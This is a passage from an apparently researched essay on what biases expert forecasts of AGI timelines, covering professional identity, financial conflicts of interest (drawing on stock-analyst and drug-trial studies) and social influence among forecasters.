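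Field thinks people may have been defensive. They may also have learned nothing new from a five-minute excerpt, or the effect may have been too small to detect, since only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text. A test of whether identity matters would have to vary the threat while keeping the information the same. For example, half of a group of translators could read that a new system will replace translators and the other half that it will help them, with the same test results for the system in both versions.

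### Economists and the effects of capable AI

Economists are a useful case because people with early timelines often suspect them of refusing to take AI seriously. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups the same questions in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. According to Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the groups were 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

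Respondents estimated the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast economic growth and other outcomes overall and under each scenario. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress, so economists as a group do not deny that AI will become very capable. Yet the median respondent in every group forecast annual growth of just 2.5%, not far above the 2% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect.

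People who agree on how likely rapid AI progress is can still disagree widely about economic growth, because they expect that progress to have different effects. Suppose three people all expect 2% growth unless AI progress is rapid. Ida gives rapid progress a 20% chance and thinks it would raise growth to 3%, so she forecasts 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 3% = 2.2%. Jon agrees with her about the effect but gives rapid progress a 40% chance, so he forecasts 2.4%. Kim agrees with Ida on the 20% chance but thinks rapid progress would raise growth to 8%, so she forecasts 3.2%. Ida's forecast is a full percentage point from Kim's and only 0.2 points from Jon's, even though Jon is the one who disagrees with her about how likely rapid progress is.

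A variance decomposition separates these two sources of disagreement across a whole group. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because, like Ida and Kim, they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025.

The study also found that differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within them, so knowing that someone is an economist tells us little about her forecast. Professional identity or training can therefore explain only a limited part of the dispute. An economist who ignores a new benchmark record may do so because she already expects capable AI but doubts that it will transform the economy, and not to protect her discipline. The record would then have little bearing on her growth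 forecast.

Professions differed somewhat in the rapid scenario, where economists forecast growth of 3.5%. Klement reports that only the AI industry insiders expected more than 4%, and suspects that they were partly promoting their own business. They may also have pictured more powerful systems, since the rapid scenario has no upper limit and can include anything from AI that barely surpasses people to AI far beyond them. The decomposition would then treat a disagreement about capabilities as one about economics, and overstate the importance of economic effects.

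The study's economists are also not typical of their profession. Karger and colleagues recruited many of them from among people who publish or speak about AI, a group that presumably excludes economists who don't take the subject seriously. The study included 27 people from the industry, so it could have missed a moderate difference between them and the economists.

### Tests of the mechanism in other fields

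Researchers have tested the psychology behind the hypothesis mostly on politics. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) reports the best-known experiment, in which Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results to interpret. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The patients who used the cream did worse, since 75% of them improved compared with 84% of the others, but the cream seems to work because 223 is the largest number in the table.

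Other participants were told that the same numbers showed the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime rising in some cities and falling in others. These participants did better when the correct answer suited their politics. The gap was widest among those who were best with numbers, which implies that clever people use their skill to defend their side. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition, because people can lose standing in their group if they give up a belief it holds.

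The finding that bias increases with skill has not held up well. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, did not find that bias increased with numerical ability, and neither did Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) in a large sample of Americans. These results weaken the case for expecting the most expert AI forecasters to be the most biased. The simpler claim that people reason better towards conclusions they like appears better supported.

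People can respond lopsidedly to evidence because of their prior beliefs rather than their professional identity. Someone with good reason to believe that gun bans work will look twice at a table that suggests they don't, just as a physicist would recheck a measurement of something moving faster than light. Similarly, a researcher might discount good news about language models because it surprises her, not because of her career. So although the identity hypothesis requires a lopsided response to evidence, finding one does not prove it.

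Another of Kahan's experiments, reported in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), is closer to the case of professional forecasters. He and his colleagues gave judges, lawyers and members of the public legal problems with politically charged details. The public split along political lines. The judges and lawyers mostly did not, although they were just as divided on questions outside the law, such as the risks of climate change. Professional training may therefore protect people's reasoning within their own field. But neither possible ruling would have made a judge's training worthless, whereas an AI forecast can imply that the forecaster's own training will become worthless. None of these experiments threatened anyone's occupation, so they show at most that the mechanism is possible among AI forecasters.

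Evidence from scientific careers involves the relevant kind of professional stake. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new theory wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they come to accept it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active and compared their subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist lived. After an eminent scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield, while other scientists published about 8% more. These outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

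So an established leader can keep new ideas out of a field, or at least discourage the people who have them. But Azoulay and his co-authors counted papers and did not measure beliefs. Few of the stars held positions that would have let them block rivals' grants or articles, and outsiders may have expected their work to be poorly received. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether the stars had discounted evidence against their theories.

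A profession's average forecast could change without anyone changing their mind, as new people join and old ones leave. This turnover is unlikely to explain the 13-year shift in AI researchers' forecast dates between 2022 and 2023, which happened much too fast to result from retirements and deaths. Newcomers are also an unlikely cause, since time in the field made no significant difference to the dates. Many established researchers must have changed their minds within about a year, even though ChatGPT may have threatened some of their own research.

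### What each side has to protect

Academics with rival methods are the group usually suspected of professional bias, which would push their forecasts later. Professional identity, as well as salary, can also bias laboratory staff. An engineer who left a university to build AGI would like to believe that it is possible, close and reachable with her employer's methods. People who work with AI do view it more favourably than the public does. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of practitioners had a favourable view of its long-term impact, against 10% of the public. In a 2025 Pew survey, the figures were 56% of experts and 17% of the public. These figures measure attitudes rather than forecast dates, and they depend heavily on the sample. The gap between Pew's experts and the 2026 paper's practitioners is 23 percentage points, the same as the gap between those practitioners and the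 public.

Early AGI dates make safety researchers' work urgent, and they would struggle to tell a funder or a student that the problem can wait a century. Safety researchers in Field's survey disagreed that AGI is too distant to worry about, but people who hold that view rarely become safety researchers, so we would expect this result even if the job had changed nobody's mind.

Professional sceptics have past statements to defend. Hubert Dreyfus, for example, had spent decades explaining why AI would fail when he refused to fill in a questionnaire about superintelligence. A critic in that position would have a lot to lose by conceding. So would an enthusiast who has built a following by predicting AGI by 2027, if it hasn't arrived by the end of that year.

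Generalist forecasters are known for starting from how often similar things have happened and distrusting dramatic stories. This approach should favour late dates, and in the 2022 tournament superforecasters did expect AI progress to come later than specialists did. But they also pride themselves on changing their minds, and by spring 2026 they expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks sooner than the experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If their identity as forecasters made them more conservative in 2022, the effect did not last long.

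Anyone can find a motive for an opponent's forecast after hearing the predicted date, whether it is early or late. An accusation of bias therefore carries weight only if the accuser said beforehand which evidence the forecaster would resist.

### How much is influence

Selection alone can produce very large differences in forecasts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a talk at Harvard University. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment was around 50%. AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of this tenfold gap probably comes from who chose to attend, since the speakers could not yet have influenced them. A profession that people spend years choosing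 and training for could easily have as strong a selection effect.

None of the evidence from AI forecasters shows that belonging to a profession changed anyone's forecast. The AI Impacts surveys found no clear difference in dates between industry and academia, and the Chicago study found that forecasts varied little between professions compared with how much they varied within them. The safety researchers in Field's survey did give different forecasts from other respondents, but Field questioned them only after they had started safety work. Profession could still shift forecasts by several years, because all these studies questioned people at only one point in their careers. The fellowship that supplied most of Field's safety researchers could test for this with little effort by asking all its applicants for their timelines, asking again a year later, and comparing those it accepted with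 those it narrowly turned down.

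## Whether money shapes AI forecasts

Nobody appears to have tracked AI forecasters as their financial stakes changed, so the best measurements of how money affects expert opinion come from studies of stock analysts and drug trials. In these fields, as in AI, the people who stand to gain often know more than outsiders.

### Stock analysts and their employers' clients

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank manages the sale, and the bank's own analysts later advise investors on whether to buy. These analysts have reason to rate the company favorably. Their bank wants more business from it, and analysts who help bring in that business can earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of colleagues who don't. A Morgan Stanley memo that reached the press in 1992 described the bank's policy as "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".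 But the analysts may also be better informed, because their bank studied the company closely before the sale.

Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, tested both explanations on 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Within a year of going public, these companies had received 214 "buy" recommendations, 112 from the banks that managed their share sales and 102 from other brokers. If the managing banks knew more, their picks should have done better. Over the next year, their picks did 5.3 percentage points worse than companies of similar size, while the other brokers' picks did 13.1 points better. Adjusting for company size, industry and the timing of the recommendation reduced the gap from 18.4 points to 15.5.

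The managing banks might have employed worse analysts, so Michaely and Womack also compared each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other banks' clients. At 12 of 14 banks, the recommendations of other banks' clients did better. If the banks were equally good at judging both, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The comparison holds the bank's skill constant, but companies choose their banks, and may choose those that already think too highly of them. Analysts who have worked on a sale may also grow sincerely attached to the company. Michaely and Womack acknowledge both possibilities, and either could explain the result without analysts misstating their opinions for money.

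Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, measured how much of each employer's revenue came from investment banking and from trading commissions. A single analyst can hardly affect these shares. Across 110,493 recommendations from 1994 to 2003, analysts whose employers depended more on this revenue gave more favourable ratings. This result does not depend on companies hiring banks whose analysts already favoured them, though optimists may still prefer to work for such employers.

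In a companion study, the same two economists found that conflicts of interest affected analysts' projections of long-term growth but not their forecasts of the next few quarters. They suggest that analysts worry the next earnings release will expose a biased forecast, but have more freedom with distant dates. AGI forecasts also concern distant dates, so the good record Todd reported for AI company leaders over six to 18 months is weak evidence that money has no effect on their longer forecasts.

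People can also be biased towards a company in which they own nothing. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to a prestigious broker. *Career concerns of banking analysts* compares forecasts by the same person, which removes differences in temperament and skill. When analysts cover a bank that might one day employ them, their first forecasts of the year are relatively optimistic and their last are relatively pessimistic, perhaps because a low forecast is easier for the bank to beat. They show no such pattern for banks that are unlikely to hire them. A researcher who hopes to join an AI company might be similarly biased years before receiving any shares.

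### Who pays for the drug trial

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of the independent studies reported that the product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of method, and more often kept participants and researchers from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often than those of other studies did.

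Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The pooled comparison also does not hold the product constant, and companies may mainly fund trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work. The same problem affects *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, in which results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding.

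Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, solved this problem by finding cases in which different funders had tested the same drugs against each other. For example, the manufacturer of the antidepressant Effexor was the sole funder of 14 trials against Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial.

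Most of this difference came from which trials were published. It shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was smaller among trials that researchers had registered in advance. Each published trial could therefore be honest while the published record was biased. An AI company could produce the same effect without pressuring anyone. If its staff honestly expect AGI at dates ranging from 2028 to 2045, but only those who say 2028 give interviews, the public will think the staff in general expect AGI sooner than they do.

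### Who gains from which date

Shares are only one of the financial interests that could affect an AI forecast. The table shows whether each interest would most plausibly make the published date for AGI earlier or later, and what could reverse that effect.

| Interest | Likely push | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in an AI company | Earlier | Early AGI from a rival could make the shares worthless |
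| Raising money from private investors | Earlier | A missed date makes the next round harder |
| Recruiting staff | Earlier | People who fear AGI may stay away |
| Selling shares to the public | Earlier | Buyers can sue over misleading claims, and a listed company benefits from targets it can beat |
| Influencing regulation | Later, to avoid rules | Earlier, if the rules would hurt rivals more |
| Research grants | Later, for alternatives to current methods | Earlier, for work on current methods |
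| Donations for AI safety work | Earlier | If AGI is too close, slow research looks pointless |
| A paying audience | Earlier for alarm, later for scepticism | The audience's taste may change |

The direction is least clear for regulation and grants, because it depends on which rules or methods are involved. A charity that funds five-year doctorates in AI safety needs donors to believe that AGI is near enough to be urgent but far enough away for the students to graduate first, so a forecast of ten years would suit it better than a forecast of two. Paying readers can reward either extreme, as in contest models of forecasting, and a writer whose subscribers came for one extreme will lose money by moving towards the middle.

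A financial interest can change what someone says or what she believes. A chief executive who privately expects AGI in 2033 may tell investors 2029. An engineer whose savings depend on her employer may come to believe that AGI will arrive in 2029, and will then give that date to everyone. Either process could explain the stock analysts' results, since neither ratings nor share prices show what an analyst privately thought.

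### What the AI data can and cannot show

The most visible sign that money shapes AI forecasts is the gap between company leaders and everyone else. Sarma and colleagues report that in early 2026, leaders of the main AI laboratories expected AGI by about 2027 to 2030. Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a date of 2047, which is 17 to 20 years later.

Money is unlikely to explain most of the gap between the leaders' dates and the survey's. The survey was more than two years old by then, and the leaders may have meant something less demanding by AGI. People without shares in AI companies have also forecast much earlier dates than the survey. Metaculus's community forecast was about 2033 at the time, only three to six years after the leaders' dates, and Sarma and colleagues place the central estimates of models based on computing power in the 2030s too. These outsiders rely partly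 on what the companies publish, so they are not completely independent. But if early dates were mainly a product of share ownership, it would be hard to explain why so many people with little financial stake give dates nearer to the leaders' than to the surveyed researchers'.

Comparing company staff with similar outsiders would be more useful than comparing chief executives with survey respondents. The AI Impacts surveys and the Chicago Fed study compared people in industry with other groups, but neither matched them by what they knew or owned.

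Research on money in universities has mostly counted grants. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined AI faculty at four leading universities and found that a majority of those with known funding sources had received money from large technology companies. It did not compare their AGI timelines with those of other professors, so we cannot tell whether corporate grants make academics expect AGI sooner. The grants might have no effect, or they might go to people who already like the companies' methods.

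No published study appears to have isolated the effect of money on AI timelines. Share awards at private companies could make such a study possible. Suppose two engineers with similar experience each receive shares worth $1 million, one just before a funding round that doubles the share price and the other just after it. The first now holds $2 million and the second $1 million, but they know the same things about the technology. If money makes people forecast earlier dates, engineers hired just before such rounds should on average give earlier dates than those hired just after. A single company hires too few people in those weeks for a precise answer, so researchers would need data from several companies and several rounds.

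### Whether early dates are marketing

Many sceptics dismiss forecasts that AGI will arrive soon as marketing. AI companies spend enormous sums on chips and data centres, and investors will supply the money only if they expect extraordinary returns. The sceptics argue that a company leader who needs this money would say AGI is close whether or not it is, so the claim should not persuade anyone.

If this is right, it is a reason to ignore leaders' forecasts, but not to expect AGI later. Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2030 a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. If leaders are 90% likely to predict it whether or not it is coming, their prediction is not evidence either way, and she should stay at 25%. If they are 90% likely to predict it when it is coming and 60% likely when it isn't, the odds rise to 1 to 2, and she should move to 33%. She should go below 25% only if leaders are more likely to predict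 it when it isn't coming than when it is. The argument does mean that people who adopted an early date because chief executives said so should give it up.

By the same reasoning, statements that seem to go against the speaker's interests deserve extra weight, and investors apparently agree. Agrawal and Chen found that a share price fell further after a downgrade when the analyst's employer had a larger conflict of interest, presumably because investors knew the analyst had been under pressure not to downgrade.

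The closest parallel in AI is Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, which he made in an essay on 12 September 2026, ahead of his company's initial public offering. ETV Bharat reports that the offering could be the largest ever. A slower industry would delay income from new models, and a chief executive who thinks his industry's products are becoming dangerous would put off some investors. Someone who cared only about the share price would therefore have had reason to choose a safer subject.

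But such a call can also serve the company's interests. A warning that AI may escape human control implies that the product is powerful. If all companies slowed down together, the leaders would keep their lead, and mandatory evaluations would cost a small competitor a larger share of its budget. A company also risks little by offering to slow down if others do, as long as it doubts that they will. METR's assessment, which continued for weeks after the essay, found that Anthropic's own progress had sped up. The essay may be sincere, but holding back a finished model is much stronger evidence of sincerity because it costs revenue immediately.

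Anthropic's reporting fits the marketing argument less well. METR compared the public version of the company's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one understated how much progress was accelerating. A company trying to impress investors would have overstated it. Companies also have reasons to hide their speed. When Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat. We therefore can't assume that everything an AI company publishes leans towards early dates.

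Some people have held on to early timelines when it seemed likely to cost them money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth by refusing, although OpenAI later let him keep them. In 2021, before he joined the company, he had published an essay predicting rapid progress, so his shares cannot have created his basic view. His case shows that an insider can sincerely expect AGI soon, but not that such a forecast is right or how common this sincerity is among those who stay. He now works for a nonprofit that gets attention largely because it forecasts early dates, which gives him a different incentive to predict them.

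Insiders also see unreleased models, which could justify forecasting earlier dates than outsiders do, but their impressions may be unreliable. Sarma and colleagues caution that evidence of AI speeding up AI research comes largely from laboratory staff, who have incentives to emphasise it. People without that incentive can also overestimate how much AI helps. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source programmers, who were not selling AI, took 19% longer to finish their work when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. If company staff make the same mistake, they would still make it without a financial stake in AI.

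### Disclosure and its side effects

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make the problem worse, although disclosure is the usual remedy and is meant to let the audience adjust. Volunteers in the experiment saw jars of coins only briefly and from a distance, then estimated their value with suggestions from advisers who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

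Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested about $20 when the volunteers did not know about the incentive, and about $24 when they did. Volunteers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and their estimates were less accurate than those of volunteers who did not know. The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the volunteers to discount their advice, or because they felt that volunteers who had been warned were responsible for their own mistakes.

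Investors seem to discount conflicted advice better than the volunteers did. Agrawal and Chen found that after analysts revised their ratings, the shares' performance over the next year was unrelated to the size of the conflict, which suggests that investors had discounted the ratings by about the right amount. Michaely and Womack had found that investors discounted the managing banks' advice too little, but their study covered newly listed companies, about which investors have less information. Professional investors see thousands of ratings and soon learn how the shares performed. Someone who reads that a forecaster owns shares in an AI company has no comparable record of AGI forecasts and outcomes from which to learn the right discount. The forecaster may also have exaggerated by a few years, expecting readers to discount the forecast.

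Even a full funding disclosure may be hard to use. The RAND centre behind the review by Sarma and colleagues states that it paid for the work from operating income and philanthropic gifts. It also publishes a list of donors and says that they have no influence on its findings. This is good practice, but a reader who has seen the list might still not know whether to move the review's dates earlier or later.

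### Betting on a date

A bet gives a forecaster a reason to be accurate, but it has to be large enough to outweigh her other incentives. If an engineer would lose $100,000 in future pay by annoying her employer with a forecast that AGI will arrive late, a $1,000 bet will not make her publish it. She might also bet for reasons unrelated to her beliefs. If her shares would rise sharply when AGI arrives, betting on a late arrival would insure her against one, even if she expects AGI soon.

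Long-term bets also have little appeal for people who expect AGI to end the world or make everyone rich, because they would have little use for the winnings afterwards. In 2017 Bryan Caplan, the economist who had criticised Tetlock's choice of questions, avoided this problem in a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI catastrophe for decades. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

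The terms reveal surprisingly little about what either man believes, because the bet is also a 13-year loan. If *r* is the yearly interest rate after inflation that they could get elsewhere, the bet is fair when the probability of catastrophe is

*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2.

At an interest rate of 2%, this gives 35%. At 5.5% it gives almost zero, so Yudkowsky could accept the bet as an ordinary loan even if he thought catastrophe very unlikely. Bets on what AI will do within a year or two mostly avoid this problem, but they test the short-term forecasts that conflicts of interest seem to distort least.

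### Independent evaluators and separation

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Refusing payment does not make a forecaster fully independent. METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees from the companies it evaluates, but ETV Bharat reports that they give it access to their models and free usage. Access alone can be a reason for bias. Ke and Yu (2006) concluded that stock analysts bias their earnings forecasts to stay on good terms with managers who can give them private information, even at brokers with no investment banking business to protect. METR's criticism of Anthropic's public report is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator that lost its access would lose the information that makes its forecasts worth reading. The incentive to please companies would be weaker if they could not withdraw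 access after an unwelcome finding.

Wall Street offers a test of whether separating experts from financial incentives reduces their bias. In a 2003 settlement with American regulators, ten large firms agreed to pay $1.4 billion and to separate their analysts from their investment bankers. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* that analysts whose firms had ties to a company were afterwards no more likely than others to rate it favourably, but were still reluctant to rate it unfavourably. Ratings in general also became less informative. A review by the GAO, the audit office of the American Congress, found that most studies associated the reforms with better recommendations. But *Career concerns of banking analysts* found that analysts' tendency to flatter possible future employers grew stronger after the settlement.

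Divestment would probably have similarly mixed results in AI. An engineer who sells her shares no longer gains if investors believe in early AGI, and she keeps inside knowledge that an outside evaluator lacks. But she still has a salary, a reputation and hopes of promotion, and she may keep the beliefs she formed while she owned the shares. Those who volunteer to sell may also be the ones who already doubted the company. Requiring everyone who publishes official forecasts to divest would avoid that last problem, but it would also discourage some well-informed people from taking the job.

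Advance registration has better evidence behind it, at least in medicine, where Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect among registered trials. AI companies could do something similar by having an outside organisation ask all their research staff the same questions on a fixed date each year and publish every answer anonymously. This would stop a company from showing the public only its most confident employees. It would not help if money had changed what most of the staff believed, although their answers to shorter-range questions would eventually show whether they had been too optimistic.

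## How seeing other people's forecasts changes one's own

Forecasters can distort each other's forecasts even with no money at stake, because most of them read what the others publish. If a hundred experts say that AGI will arrive in the 2030s, but they all read the same reports and each other's posts, their forecasts amount to far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

### What a hundred opinions are worth

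Suppose that *n* forecasters are equally reliable, so that each one's error has the same variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the group's average then has the variance

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent forecasters would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions in the group:

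*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of ρ = 0.3, 100 experts are worth 100/30.7, or about 3.3, independent opinions. A thousand experts would also be worth about 3.3, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ. Even with a correlation of 0.05, 100 experts are worth only about 17.

*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) notes that people who rely on the same source will have correlated beliefs even if they never talk. If they do talk, their errors become more correlated, but their forecasts may improve. For example, if twelve forecasters have independent errors of typically about ten years, their average will typically be off by 2.9 years (10/√12). If all twelve see the average and adopt it, each will typically be off by only 2.9 years, and the average will be unchanged.

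A reader who mistakes the twelve matching forecasts for independent judgements, each off by about 2.9 years, will expect their average to be off by only 0.8 years. The group will seem more than three times as reliable to that reader, even though it has become no more accurate.

### Copying in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested whether information cascades form among real people. One after another, participants privately saw a draw from a hidden urn and publicly guessed which of two urns it was, earning money if they were right. When the first few guesses matched, later participants usually followed them, as the theory predicts, even if their own draw suggested the other urn.

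Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added a version that rewarded people for conforming, which also produced substantial cascades. But Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, point out that earlier experiments had contradicted each other on crucial points. In their own larger version, with 227 people, fewer than 10% could make the deductions that the theory requires. People who can't work out when to copy others will sometimes follow their own evidence when, in theory, they should copy, and this gives the people after them new information. Real cascades may therefore be more fragile than theoretical ones.

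### Two experiments with different conclusions

AI forecasters usually see each other's forecasts as numbers rather than as choices between two options. Two experiments on sharing numerical forecasts are often cited as conflicting evidence.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned up to 1.40 francs for each answer, depending on its accuracy. Between answers, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers or nothing. They sat in separate cubicles and gained nothing by agreeing with each other.

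Participants who saw other people's answers moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The true answer also tended to end up closer to the edge of the group's range, which made the range a less reliable guide. These participants nevertheless became more confident than those who had not seen other people's answers.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, came to a more hopeful conclusion. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar. In 13 groups of 40, everyone had the same number of contacts, and in another 13, one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than anyone else. People in these groups gave an estimate, then revised it twice after seeing the average of their contacts' estimates, without exchanging arguments. The other 320 people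 revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

| | Equal contacts | One central person |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of estimates | Fell 43% | Fell 42% |
| Error of the group's mean | Fell 10% | No reliable change overall |
| Same, when the central person pulled towards the truth | – | Fell 43% |
| Same, when the central person pulled away from it | – | Rose 19% |

People working alone improved their individual estimates by only 3%, and their group averages did not improve, so a second chance to think does not explain the gain in the equal groups. In the groups with a central person, the change in the group's estimate correlated strongly (0.92) with the distance between that person's first estimate and the group's.

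The average in the equal groups improved because people whose first estimates were more accurate changed them less. For example, three forecasters might expect a milestone in 2034, 2040 and 2046, when the right answer is 2032. If each gives 40% weight to her own date and 60% to the average of the other two, their dates move closer together but still average 2040. If the most accurate forecaster gives her own date 80% weight and the others still give theirs 40%, the average after one round is 2038.8. If the least accurate forecaster is the one who gives her own date 80%, the average is 2041.2.

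### Why the results differ

Becker and his co-authors think the Zurich study found no improvement in the group average because it was too small. Their simulations, based on the study's published data, suggest that it could have missed a real improvement. The result can't be due to a dominant individual, because everyone in the study saw the same information and had the same number of contacts.

The two teams also measured group accuracy differently. A few enormous guesses distorted the Zurich averages. For the murders, the ordinary mean was 838, while the true number was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which limits the effect of huge guesses and gave 174. Even so, they noticed a slight fall in collective error, especially among participants who saw only the average. Most people had guessed too low, and the inflated average pulled them up towards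 the truth. Lorenz and colleagues warned that the effect might differ for other questions.

The two experiments' results differ less than their conclusions do. In both, people's estimates converged sharply. Becker cites Simon Farrell's reanalysis of the Zurich data, which found that individuals became more accurate, as they did in the later experiment. The remaining dispute is whether the group's average also improves.

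Becker's later work makes that less certain. In another experiment for his dissertation, participants forecast financial outcomes instead of counting sweets. Individuals again improved, but the groups converged on the average of their original forecasts. He acknowledges that there may have been an effect too weak to detect. Forecasting AI is more like forecasting financial outcomes than counting sweets, so it is safer to expect that exchanging forecasts helps individuals and leaves the average about where it was.

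Researchers also disagree about how much the pattern of contacts matters. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the accuracy of crowds. Almaatouq and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four datasets covering 4,002 people and concluded that considering the network alone is not enough. People's initial estimates also matter, according to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. A central person may even help a group if most members share an error that she does not.

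### What disagreement costs an analyst

Unlike these participants, stock analysts can lose their jobs for disagreeing. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000), Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after forecasts that strayed from the consensus, even when the forecasts were equally accurate. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus.

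This fits the models in which forecasters copy each other to protect their reputations. But newcomers also have good reason to learn from people who know more than they do, so fear of dismissal may not have caused the caution. Even if nobody changed a forecast out of fear, the dismissals would narrow the range of published forecasts because people who disagree would leave.

A junior AI researcher may face something similar if she publishes a forecast that her supervisor finds absurd. An earnings forecast can be checked within months, but she might wait her whole early career for evidence that she was right.

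### What AI experts think their colleagues believe

People can only conform to what they think others believe, and they may be wrong. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience, which they call digital minds. Participants gave the probability that such systems would exist by 2040. They also guessed the median answer of the other experts in their group, and part of their pay depended on how accurate these guesses were.

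| Group | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy (18 people) | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research (18) | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields (20) | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting (7) | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise (4) | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts underestimated their colleagues' answers by 18 percentage points, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. One possible explanation is that social or professional pressure keeps people from saying in public that digital minds may come soon, so their colleagues think the view is rarer than it is. Another is self-selection. People who take digital minds seriously are more likely to answer a survey about them, and participants may not have allowed for this when they guessed. In that case, their guesses could still have been accurate for the profession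 as a whole. Caviola and Saad also suggest that participants may have believed they had special insight, or that others were generally too conservative. They warn against drawing firm conclusions.

Four of the five groups in the table guessed between 30% and 34%, although their actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. Participants may simply have had little idea what their group thought and guessed about a third. That would explain why the academics, whose median was 35%, looked well informed and the forecasters, who guessed twice their actual median, looked badly informed. Social pressure against early dates can't explain the forecasters' error, which was in the opposite direction, though there were only seven forecasters.

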